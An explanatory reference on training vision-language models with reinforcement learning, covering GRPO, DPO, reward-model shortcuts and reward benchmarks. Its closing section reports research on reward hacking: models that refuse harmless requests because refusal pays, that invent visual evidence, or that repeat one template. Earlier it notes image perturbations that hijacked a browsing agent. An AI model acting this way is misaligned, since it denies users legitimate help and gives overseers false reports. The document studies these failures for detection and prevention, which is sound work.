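# Open problems in aligning vision-language models with reinforcement learning: robustness, evaluation and transfer across modalities

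## How reinforcement learning aligns a vision-language model

A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder, so that it takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and documents, help read medical scans and operate computer interfaces. Developers first train the model on large collections of images and text, then train it to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model generates its own responses, some procedure gives each one a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

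This last stage is now a standard way to make the models more accurate at visual reasoning, more truthful about what an image shows, and safer. However, a model can often earn the reward without using the image, a weakness that text-only training doesn't have.

### From an image to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. An image must also be converted to vectors before the language model can process it. In LLaVA, a widely copied open model from 2023, a vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes vectors that describe them. A projector, a small neural network, then maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The resulting image tokens join the question's tokens in one sequence, from which the language model generates its answer one token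 at a time.

The design is modular and efficient to train, but *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, revised 2026) points out that it can leave vision as a secondary pathway attached to a system built for text. The survey also describes a newer design, used in models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which developers train a single network on text, images, audio and video together. The output is still mostly text, and the same reinforcement learning methods apply because they need only the probability that the model gives to each response.

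In both designs the model has learned many regularities about the world from text, such as that grass is green and kitchens have sinks, so it can plausibly answer many questions about a picture from the question alone. Li and colleagues list overreliance on this language prior as one reason why methods from text-only models do not carry over unchanged.

### What alignment means here

Some authors use "alignment" to mean matching image vectors to text vectors, which the projector does. In reinforcement learning, the word refers to behaviour. An aligned vision-language model gives the kind of answer that people prefer, makes true statements about the image, and refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. A model that declined every question about a photograph with a knife in it would do well on a test of harmful requests but would not help a cook. The survey *Aligning Multimodal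 LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists benchmarks for harmful content and also MOSSBench, which tests for oversensitivity to safe queries.

Failures of truthfulness go by the name of hallucination: a statement about the image that the image does not support. The standard measure for captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which counts objects that a caption names and the image does not contain. It comes in two versions:

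```
CHAIR per instance = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

CHAIR per sentence = sentences naming an absent object / all sentences
```

Suppose a model writes "A dog lies on a sofa beside a cat and a lamp", and the picture has no cat. One of the four objects mentioned is false, so the per-instance CHAIR score is 25%. The only sentence contains a false object, so the per-sentence score is 100%. Lower scores are better. CHAIR needs a reliable list of the objects in each image, and it doesn't detect other errors, such as a wrong colour or count. A model can also lower its score by naming fewer objects, so a drop in CHAIR is weak evidence of improvement unless the captions still cover as much of the image as before.

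### The training loop

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the correspondence. The state is the image, the prompt and whatever tokens the model has written so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training then repeats four steps:

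1. Take an image and a question from the training set.
2. Sample several responses from the current model.
3. Compute a reward for each response.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that responses with higher rewards become more probable.

*Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes a version of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a reasoning trace (intermediate text) and then a final answer, which it puts in a marked box so that a program can find it. The program compares the boxed answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training aims to maximize the average reward over all the questions.

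In this loop, the model learns only from the reward, and Nguyen and colleagues call designing the reward arguably the most challenging part. They sort rewards by source.

**Human preferences.** Annotators compare two responses to the same image and question and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses in place of the annotators during reinforcement learning. It learns to score the preferred response higher than the rejected one. In an early case, 28 crowd workers made 10,000 comparisons between pairs of LLaVA's responses, picking the less hallucinated or more helpful one. A later dataset, MM-RLHF, has 120,000 comparison pairs and took 58 annotators and experts two months. People catch things that no rule expresses, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another.

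An existing model can also score the responses. One captioning project used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The project multiplied CLIP's similarity score by 50 and subtracted 10, so a similarity of 0.2 gave a reward of 0 and a similarity of 0.3 gave a reward of 5. Other projects have used GPT-4V to rate responses for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and safety. This scales far better than human annotation, but the trained model inherits the judge's errors. A learned scorer, whether it imitates people or another model, can also pick up text-only shortcuts, which are patterns in the wording that predict a good score without the image.

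A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by a fixed rule. For a mathematics problem, the rule checks the final answer. For locating an object, it can divide the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area they cover, which gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Many systems add a small format reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. Rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they need a known answer, and a rule for boxes cannot judge a description or a refusal. Reward hacking is also still possible, where the model raises its reward without doing the intended task better.

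### GRPO, and a guess that earns full credit

The most common algorithm for the update step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning in text. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict the model's expected reward, then scores each response by how far its reward is above or below that prediction. GRPO drops the critic and compares each response's reward with those of other responses the model sampled for the same prompt. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao et al., 2025), this roughly halves memory and compute.

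For a group of N responses with rewards r_1 to r_N, the credit that response i receives, its advantage, is

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_N)) / std(r_1, …, r_N)
```

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. The update also limits how much the probabilities can change on the basis of a single batch.

Suppose a vision-language model is shown a photograph of a ripe banana on a dimly lit kitchen table and asked, "What colour is the banana?" The known answer is "yellow". The model samples four responses.

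| Response | Route to the answer | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locates the banana beside a cup and describes its yellow skin | Yellow | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Notes that bananas are usually yellow; uses nothing in the picture | Yellow | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Locates the banana beside the cup and misjudges its shade | Green | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Notes that shops often sell unripe bananas; uses nothing in the picture | Green | 0 | −1 |

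The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, 0.58, gives ±0.87 instead.) The guess in response 2 gets the same credit as the observation in response 1. Response 3, which found the right object but got the shade wrong, is penalized as much as the bad guess in response 4. GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token in it, so training makes the remark that bananas are usually yellow more probable along with the answer.

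Groups with few successes make this worse. If only one of the four responses is correct, its advantage rises to about +1.73 while the others fall to −0.58, so a lucky guess on a hard question is reinforced more strongly than either correct response in the example above. If all four responses earn the same reward, all their advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal from the reward.

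How much harm this does depends on the training questions. With enough photographs of green and brown bananas in the set, answering "yellow" out of habit would be wrong often enough to lose reward. But the reward itself never distinguishes an answer based on the image from one based on habit. *SIVA-RL* (2026) treats this as a general limitation of multimodal training with verifiable rewards, because a reward for the final answer gives no direct signal about whether the model relied on the relevant visual evidence. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) focuses on a related failure, in which the model is rewarded for a correct answer that its own reasoning does not support. The problem extends to models that check other models' work. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) notes that a visual verifier trained with a right-or-wrong reward can score highly by guessing or by following superficial patterns.

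### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Reward is only one part of what the update maximises. *Genesis* (2026) states the usual aim: get the highest expected reward while staying close, on each prompt, to the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. GRPO enforces closeness with a penalty. Leaving out the limit on the size of each update, its objective is

```
average over the group of (new probability / old probability) × A_i
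    − β × drift
```

The "old" model is the one that wrote the current batch of responses, so it changes as training proceeds. Drift is measured from a fixed model, normally the starting one, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, the algorithm divides the current model's probability for each token in the sampled responses by the starting model's probability, takes the logarithm, and averages the results. A token whose probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.6 contributes log 2, or about 0.69, and one whose probability has not changed contributes zero. The constant β sets how heavily drift is penalized. Wu and colleagues write that a larger β makes training safer and possibly slower.

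The penalty discourages the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well, and it protects the model's existing abilities. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning for multimodal reasoning, calls it the mainstream remedy in this field for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on new tasks. The penalty offers little protection against blind guessing. The starting model already assigns "yellow" a high probability as the colour of a banana, so a policy can rely on such guesses without moving far from the starting model.

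### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same human or machine comparisons but needs neither a reward model nor fresh responses during training. Each training example is an image and a prompt with a preferred response and a rejected one. For each response, the algorithm computes the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. With "gap" for the preferred response's value minus the rejected response's value, the loss is

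```
loss = −log σ(β × gap)
```

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Minimising the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the frozen copy plays the part that the drift penalty plays in GRPO. Nguyen and colleagues judge DPO simpler, more stable and cheaper, often with equal or better results on benchmarks, though less flexible because every objective has to take the form of comparisons. It also depends heavily on who wrote the responses. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* notes that data from people or from a stronger model such as GPT-4 can differ so much from the trained model's own output that training overlooks details of the image. The same survey finds that many methods build their preferred and rejected examples mainly by varying the text, which leaves the image underused.

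### From preferences to verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning from human preferences was established for text models by 2022, and researchers applied it to vision-language models in 2023, chiefly to reduce hallucination. The 10,000 comparisons of LLaVA's responses date from that year. In 2024, the RLHF-V project had annotators correct hallucinated passages themselves, which produced 5,733 pairs showing exactly where a response went wrong, while other groups replaced annotators with models. DPO was the usual training method in this period. The shift towards rule-based rewards began in January 2025, when DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, a text model that had learned long chains of reasoning largely from such rewards. By March, several groups had applied the method to images, in projects such as R1-V, VLM-R1 and MM-Eureka, and in April *Reinforced MLLM* tabulated rule-based rewards for object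 detection, segmentation and video. Preference training is still in use. *StructReward* (August 2026) described verifiable rewards as a central mechanism of post-training, but said that most multimodal methods still rely primarily on whether the final answer is correct. The banana example therefore describes common practice, although a growing number of methods also reward intermediate steps or consistency between the reasoning and the answer.

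### What the surveys leave open

Surveys of the field often list robustness, evaluation and generalisation as unsolved problems. Text models have these problems too, but adding images makes each one harder.

Robustness means that a model keeps behaving well when its input changes in ways that should not matter, or when someone alters the input to mislead it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to a particular reward or preference dataset and then perform poorly outside training. An attacker can change an image's pixel values slightly without a visible difference, whereas a reader can often notice changes to text. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* cites an experiment in which such perturbations, in images that a web-browsing agent encountered, made the agent pursue the attacker's goals. The survey adds that nobody has systematically validated the robustness of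 these agents in open environments. Glare, blur or a different camera angle can matter too, because they all alter the image tokens. The model's two inputs can also contradict each other, as when a caption misdescribes a photograph, so the model needs a way to determine which one to rely on.

Evaluation has the same ambiguity as the reward. A model can answer a question about an image correctly by using the picture or by relying on the question's wording, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two. Li and colleagues conclude that the variety of benchmarks has grown faster than their fidelity. They cite evidence that language models score above chance on multiple-choice tests without access to the question, and they observe that questions generated automatically from captions often require little visual reasoning. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* adds that most alignment studies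 test their methods in only a few areas, such as hallucination, conversation or safety, so a gain in one area is weak evidence of a gain in the others.

Wu and colleagues report that robust generalisation across domains and viewpoints is still limited. *Reinforced MLLM* finds that models trained on a narrow range of benchmarks, especially small models, transfer poorly to changing environments and to modalities such as audio or three-dimensional layouts. Text tasks share a vocabulary, and a rule that checks a number in one task will usually work in another. With an unfamiliar kind of image, such as a medical scan for a model trained on photographs, the encoder can misrepresent the input before any reasoning starts, and better reasoning will not restore details that the image tokens have lost. Each new modality also needs its own reward, because a rule that measures the overlap of boxes has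 no meaning for a sound recording.

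## Choosing a reward and testing it before training

Before training, a developer has to choose whether responses will be scored by a fixed rule, a reward model or an existing vision-language model prompted to act as a judge. The policy will learn the scorer's mistakes, but the developer can find many of them beforehand by testing the scorer on pairs of responses where the better one is already known.

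### What each kind of reward can score

A rule needs a known answer, so it can't score responses to a request such as "Describe this street". Where a rule does apply, it is usually the most dependable choice, but a rule that checks only the final answer ignores the reasoning before it. To build *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) sampled ten responses to each of a set of exam and mathematics questions about images, then kept one response with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. Experts read the reasoning behind the right answers, and the team discarded 40% of the samples because that reasoning was flawed. A rule that checks only the answer would have given those flawed responses full reward. The models dated from 2024, so the share may be lower today.

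To build a reward model, developers usually take a vision-language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The reward model can score descriptions, refusals and tone, and it needs only one pass through the network per response. However, the score comes without an explanation, and its quality depends on the comparisons in the training data.

A judge needs no extra training. The developer writes the criteria into the prompt, and the judge can explain its verdict. It is slower because it generates text, and its verdict can depend on which response it reads first. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore showed each pair of responses to each judge five times in shuffled order and took the majority verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, but two large open models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B,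 lost 1.7 and 2.6 points between one vote and five. Both open models were right less than half the time on this deliberately hard benchmark, and voting makes a judge's usual answer more consistent whether or not it is correct.

Training a model specifically to judge helps more. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 14.7 points after training to score one response at a time, and 9.2 points after training to compare two. The first version was better at spotting hallucinations, and the second was better at judging reasoning. Judges also have biases. Li, Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured text written by models, or particular writing styles.

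Some scorers grade each step of the reasoning instead of the whole response, which would catch the flawed solutions that Yasunaga's experts found. *ViLBench* (2025) tested vision-language models as both kinds of scorer and found that neither kind was consistently better. Stronger vision-language models were not necessarily better scorers. When a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 73,600 step-level examples selected among responses from OpenAI's o1, average accuracy was 3.3% higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

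### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs of chosen and rejected responses with the Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. With r for the score that the model gives a response, the loss is

```
loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))
```

where σ is the same logistic function as in DPO. If the model scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 1.31. Developers then measure accuracy on pairs outside the training set, as the share in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%.

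The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score therefore has no stable meaning across prompts. A reward of 0.8 might be high for one photograph and low for another. GRPO can still use these scores because it subtracts the average reward for each prompt, but a developer who keeps every response above a fixed score could end up with a poor selection.

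Anything that separates chosen responses from rejected ones will lower the loss, even length or phrasing, so a reward model can learn text-only shortcuts.

### Giving the reward model extra facts

Weak reward models were already a practical problem in 2023, when Sun, Shen and colleagues trained LLaVA on the 10,000 human comparisons mentioned earlier to produce LLaVA-RLHF (*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*). Their reward model started from a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, so it had the same weaknesses in vision as the policy it was supposed to correct. In early runs, it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations.

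To fix this, they gave the reward model more information than the policy had. Along with the image, prompt and response, the reward model received five human-written captions of the image or, for one set of questions, three written explanations of the answer. If a response mentioned a cat and none of the captions did, the reward model could use that, as well as the image, to score the response lower. They supplied this text both when training the reward model and when using it. They also penalized wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and penalized length because longer responses tended to contain more hallucinations.

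They compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on two tests, where higher scores are better. LLaVA-Bench measures general quality relative to GPT-4's answers, and MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| With extra facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

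Plain reinforcement learning raised general quality by seven points but did not change the hallucination score. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy writing longer responses, which the reward model scored highly. The full method improved both scores, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties. MMHal-Bench is also small, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on it. The method needs captions for every training image, and captions omit details, so they can't be used to confirm a true statement about an object they don't mention.

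### Text-only shortcuts

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested reward models for text-only shortcuts using three public preference datasets. GPT-4V made the comparisons in VLFeedback. The rejected answers in POVID are good answers with hallucinations inserted. RLHF-V contains responses that people corrected by hand. They trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from InternVL2-8B, and tested every model on all three datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

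| Training data | VLFeedback test | POVID test | RLHF-V test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% when the test data came from the same dataset as the training data and 68.1% when it came from a different one. The model trained on POVID got every POVID test pair right but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V, even though all three datasets are meant to reward faithful and helpful answers.

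The team then removed the images from both training and testing. Average accuracy on matching data fell by only 1.2 points, and the text-only model still reached 99.5% on POVID. When models trained with images were tested without them, accuracy fell by 2.8 points. High accuracy on matching data is therefore very weak evidence that a reward model has learned to compare a response with a picture.

Response length explains a little of this. The chosen response was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a preference for longer responses would raise accuracy on RLHF-V and lower it on POVID. But when the team balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models remained nearly as accurate. In POVID, the team also found that inserting hallucinations often added descriptions the question hadn't asked for, and that the reward model learned to treat such digressions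 as a sign of a bad response.

More data and larger models didn't remove the problem. A reward model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions transferred to the other datasets almost as well as one trained on 79,000 (78.8% versus 79.3%). Dividing images into more patches helped somewhat, presumably because it made visual detail easier to learn, but the benefit soon levelled off.

### Measuring and reducing the dependence on text

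To measure how much a reward model depends on these patterns, Li, Wen and colleagues introduced shortcut-failure degradation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the reward model normally, and train a second copy on the same data without images.
2. Run the text-only copy on a different dataset.
3. Divide that dataset into the pairs the text-only copy ranks correctly and the pairs it gets wrong.
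4. Measure the normal model's accuracy on each group and subtract the second figure from the first.

Suppose the text-only copy ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly. If the normal model gets 63 of those 70 right (90%) but only 15 of the other 30 (50%), the degradation is 40 points. The team measured an average degradation of 39.5 points across the six combinations of training and test data, with a range from 14.2 to 57.5. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, because pairs that the text-only copy ranks incorrectly may be harder or have doubtful labels, which would lower any model's accuracy on them. Still, such a large average gap makes it hard to argue that these reward models rely mainly on the image.

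The same text-only copy can improve training. Li, Wen and colleagues trained both copies side by side and multiplied the normal model's loss on each pair by a weight:

```
weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + normal loss)
```

If the text-only copy has a loss of 1.5 on a pair and the normal model has a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.75. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.4, the weight is 0.2. Pairs that need the image therefore count for more than pairs that can be judged from the text alone. The developer discards the text-only copy after training, so using the reward model takes no extra compute.

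Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on matching data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller models with 2 and 4 billion parameters also improved, by 6.4 and 6.8 points. Reweighting only partly solves the problem, since a gap of about 12 points remains between matching and unfamiliar data. Reweighting also can't help much if almost no pair in the training set requires the image.

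The team next tested the reward models with best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N responses and the reward model picks one. With 64 responses per question, the reweighted models picked better answers than the standard ones on all three tests, as judged by GPT-4o. On MM-Vet, a broad test of visual skills, the policy scored 43.4 without selection and 39.9 when the standard RLHF-V reward model chose its answers, even though that model had been 87% accurate on its own test data. With the reweighted version, the policy scored 44.5.

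### What the reward benchmarks test

Public benchmarks contain pairs from outside a developer's own dataset. VL-RewardBench has 1,250, of which 749 concern hallucination, 318 reasoning and 183 general requests. Li, Wei and colleagues made it difficult by running four small models over a large pool of general and hallucination pairs and keeping those that all four misjudged. People then checked the labels. Gemini models scored above 95% on randomly chosen pairs from the same sources, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model when the benchmark launched, scored 67.2% on the final set.

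This selection affects what the scores mean. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used to pick the pairs, scored 28.3%, far below chance. The paper concludes that judges make more errors on basic perception than on reasoning. Some models had error rates above 67% on whether an object is present, while the average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%. Part of that difference comes from how the benchmark was built, because the reasoning pairs did not go through the small-model filter.

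Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 response pairs in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. Experts labelled the long responses, and the other labels came from existing answer keys. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy at launch, 72%. Most models did worst on reasoning and safety, particularly on recognizing hateful content.

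Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2, late 2025) has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing text and images together, and reasoning. Most of it concerns systems that output images, and only 350 of the reasoning pairs have text-only responses, so its overall score is of limited use for the models in this reference.

The most recent results on all three come from Li, Fan and colleagues, who tested a small scoring layer on top of Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model.

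| Benchmark | Best model at launch | Scoring layer on Qwen3-VL-32B, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 67.2% | 72.4% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 72% | 73.3% on the 4,711 public pairs |
| MMRB2, average of four tasks | – | 59.9% |

Other judges score higher on both benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 73.4% on the same public pairs of Multimodal RewardBench. Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted as an ordinary judge, reaches 64.6% on MMRB2, nearly five points above the scoring layer. The commercial judges in the comparison all date from 2024, so it doesn't show how well current ones would do.

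The choice of average can also reverse a ranking. In January 2025, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reported 65.8% on VL-RewardBench for a reward model with 7 billion parameters, below the 72.4% of the newer model in the table. But when the benchmark's three categories count equally, the older model scores 70.0% and the newer one 64.9%. Hallucination makes up 60% of the pairs, so the ordinary average mostly reflects performance on that category.

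Even a category score can mislead. Part of the safety section of Multimodal RewardBench pairs images of people with questions such as whether the person is rich or poor, and the right response is "unclear". Li, Fan and colleagues trained scoring layers with the same recipe on two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% on this part and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. The smaller model tended to give higher scores to shorter responses and the larger one to longer responses, so the category was measuring a length preference.

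Other benchmarks fill some of the gaps. *VLRMBench* (2025) has 12 tasks, which according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cover reasoning steps, whole responses and written criticism. *BaseReward* (2025) also tests multimodal reward models on text-only benchmarks, to see whether they can still score plain text. *Omni-Reward* (2025) notes that the field has no unified way to test scorers against specific written criteria across different kinds of input. This gap matters for judges because being able to write new criteria is one of the main reasons to use them.

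### A reward model without human labels

The scoring layers in the October 2026 study show how directly the training pairs determine what a reward model learns. Li, Fan and colleagues left Qwen3-VL unchanged and trained only a linear layer that turns its internal vectors into a score. This layer has 2,048 parameters for the 2-billion-parameter model. The chosen responses were captions from the web, and the rejected ones were mostly the same captions with a small edit, such as changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". A simple program makes 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds. The team used one labelled benchmark to decide which layer of Qwen3-VL to read from, and otherwise needed no human preferences.

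Editing a single fact in a caption keeps the author, the style and usually the length the same. Other ways of making pairs worked badly. When the rejected caption came from a different image, the model learned to recognize the topic and scored lower on Multimodal RewardBench than before training. When the team paired human captions with model-written ones, the model learned to tell human writing from machine writing and scored 36%, worse than guessing.

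The mathematics explains why. Let d be the difference between the internal vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. With a standard penalty on large weights, the best weights w satisfy

```
w = (β / λ) × average of [ σ(−β w·d) × d ]
```

where β scales the scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The σ term is the probability that the layer still ranks the pair wrongly. The weights are therefore an average of the differences between chosen and rejected responses, in which the pairs that remain difficult count most. If those differences mainly reflect authorship, so will the reward. The optimizer used in practice doesn't solve exactly this problem, so the formula is a guide to the trained layers rather than a precise description.

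### Whether a benchmark rank predicts usefulness

Li, Wei and colleagues had six judges choose among eight responses to each question in MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with images. Judges that scored higher on VL-RewardBench also picked better answers, with correlations of 0.946 for one policy's responses and 0.914 for another's. Using GPT-4o as the judge raised the second policy's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%.

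However, the correlation of 0.914 comes from only six judges, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. The two tests also overlap, because some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro, and a judge that can solve the exam questions itself has an advantage in both.

Two reward models can have nearly the same average score on a benchmark and still differ in ways that only the separate category scores show. Li, Fan and colleagues sorted their edited captions by how much the edit lowered the similarity score from CLIP, an image-text matching model, and trained one scoring layer on each extreme. The two layers scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the categories of Multimodal RewardBench that they considered informative. On VL-RewardBench, they scored 72.0% and 78.4% on hallucination pairs, but 63.4% and 56.8% on reasoning pairs. The equal-weight averages of those two categories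 are 67.7% and 67.6%.

In a second experiment, the team trained a scoring layer on the policies' own errors. They sampled captions and answers from small Qwen3-VL models, labeled them using CHAIR and answer keys, and formed 3,462 pairs of better and worse responses. They then used the layer to select one of 16 captions for each image. The selected captions scored 5.1 points lower on per-sentence CHAIR than the policies' default captions (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). On captioning prompts left out of training, the reduction was 4.1 points.

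The same layer scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for the layer it replaced. Accuracy on the hallucination pairs dropped from 76.9% to 68.8%, even though the new layer was better at choosing captions with fewer hallucinations. The detailed results are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which reports lower scores on every reward benchmark. On MMRB2 reasoning, the score rose from 53.3% to 53.9%, and a version built on a 4-billion-parameter model improved slightly on VL-RewardBench.

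These results are compatible because the two tasks require different comparisons. Benchmark pairs usually contain responses from other models, with an error clear enough for annotators to agree on. Best-of-N selection compares many responses from one policy, which resemble each other and often share the same mistakes. When Li, Fan and colleagues inserted a single error into a caption, every scorer they tried scored the original higher at least 93% of the time. Yet the layers trained on edited captions couldn't identify the most truthful of 16 real captions. The new layer had learned from that kind of choice. CHAIR supplied both the new layer's labels and its final score, so the gain shows only that the captions mention fewer absent objects. They may also have become less informative.

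A benchmark that separates a strong judge from a poor one can still fail to correctly rank two reward models that are built on the same network and score within a few points of each other. Developers can reasonably use a benchmark to rule out weak scorers, but the final choice needs a test on the policy they intend to train.

### Four checks before training

The evidence supports four checks, which go from the cheapest evidence of a shortcut to the closest imitation of real use.

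1. **Remove the image.** Run the scorer on its test pairs with the images withheld. For a reward model, also train a text-only copy. If accuracy falls by only a point or two, the test set can't show whether the scorer uses the image, and the developer should look separately at the pairs that the text-only copy gets wrong. (The policy needs a similar test, which measures its blind accuracy.)

2. **Change one fact.** Take a correct response, alter one colour, number or position, and keep the length the same. The score should fall. Then rewrite the response without changing its truth, and the score should stay about the same. The second half catches scorers that react to any edit. Li, Fan and colleagues found that a judge based on the response's probability under an untrained model preferred the original to an equally true rewrite 91% of the time.

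3. **Change the dataset.** Test on preference data that other people collected in another way, and report each category separately. Check for overlap first. RLAIF-V, a popular preference dataset, shares 326 of the 1,247 pairs in the released version of VL-RewardBench. Models fine-tuned on it scored 80% on the shared pairs, while models that had never seen them scored between 60% and 64%. On the remaining pairs the advantage disappeared.

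4. **Test on the policy's own outputs.** Sample perhaps 16 responses per prompt from the model that will go into training, and let the scorer choose. Compare its choices with a random response, the policy's default response and, where answers are short, the most common answer. In the October 2026 study the most common answer beat the scoring layer by 1.4 to 3.8 points on two standard sets of questions. On harder questions, where the 8-billion-parameter policy was often confidently wrong, it was right 66.8% of the time against 77.6% for the 2-billion-parameter scoring layer. Judge the chosen responses with a measure that played no part in training the scorer, and have people read some of them.

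## Detecting reward hacking during training

A scorer can pass every check before training and still fail during it, because the policy starts to write responses that the checks didn't cover. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher reward usually goes with a better response. Later, the policy can drift towards unusual responses that the scorer rates too highly, so the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

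*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a clear case of reward hacking in text-only mathematics. A small model fine-tuned to check answers did well on fixed test data, so the researchers used it as the reward. At each checkpoint they also had GPT-4o score the policy's responses to 1,000 sampled training questions. The two scores stayed close for about 450 iterations, then diverged. GPT-4o's score eventually fell steeply, and training collapsed.

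Detecting reward hacking requires a second judgement of the same responses, from a source that is not used in training. Researchers often call this source the oracle, although it is usually a stronger model.

### An experiment with deliberately flawed rewards

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on deliberately imperfect rewards. Most of the experiments use safety questions, and others use questions about charts. Each safety prompt pairs an image with a request, and the model has to decide whether to answer or refuse. A larger Qwen model labelled each prompt as benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference response for it: a normal answer for benign prompts, a short refusal for risky ones, and an answer with a safety note for ambiguous ones.

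The team found three forms of hacking:

- **Decision hacking:** the model refuses harmless requests because refusing pays well.
- **Evidence hacking:** the model mentions visual details to collect credit without relying on them, or invents them. In one chart example, the policy gave the right answer and made up the visual evidence for it.
- **Reward-form hacking:** the model converges on one template whatever the input.

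A single response can show more than one of these at once.

The paper's simplest reward for the safety questions, called outcome-only, uses the risk label and a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "unable to". It doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so it is cruder than the right-or-wrong rewards described earlier.

| Prompt | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
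| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A model that always recognized risk would earn the most by refusing risky prompts and answering benign ones. But suppose it is unsure, and gives a probability p that a prompt is risky rather than benign. The expected rewards are

```
refuse:  3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5

answer: −3p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 4.5p
```

Refusing gets a higher average reward whenever p is above one third. In the training set without ambiguous prompts, 234 of the 649 prompts (36%) are risky, so a policy that ignored the image and the question would average +0.12 by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything. Each word also reduces the reward by 0.01, so a ten-word answer to a benign question gets about 1.5 and a hundred-word answer about 0.6, whether or not the answer is true.

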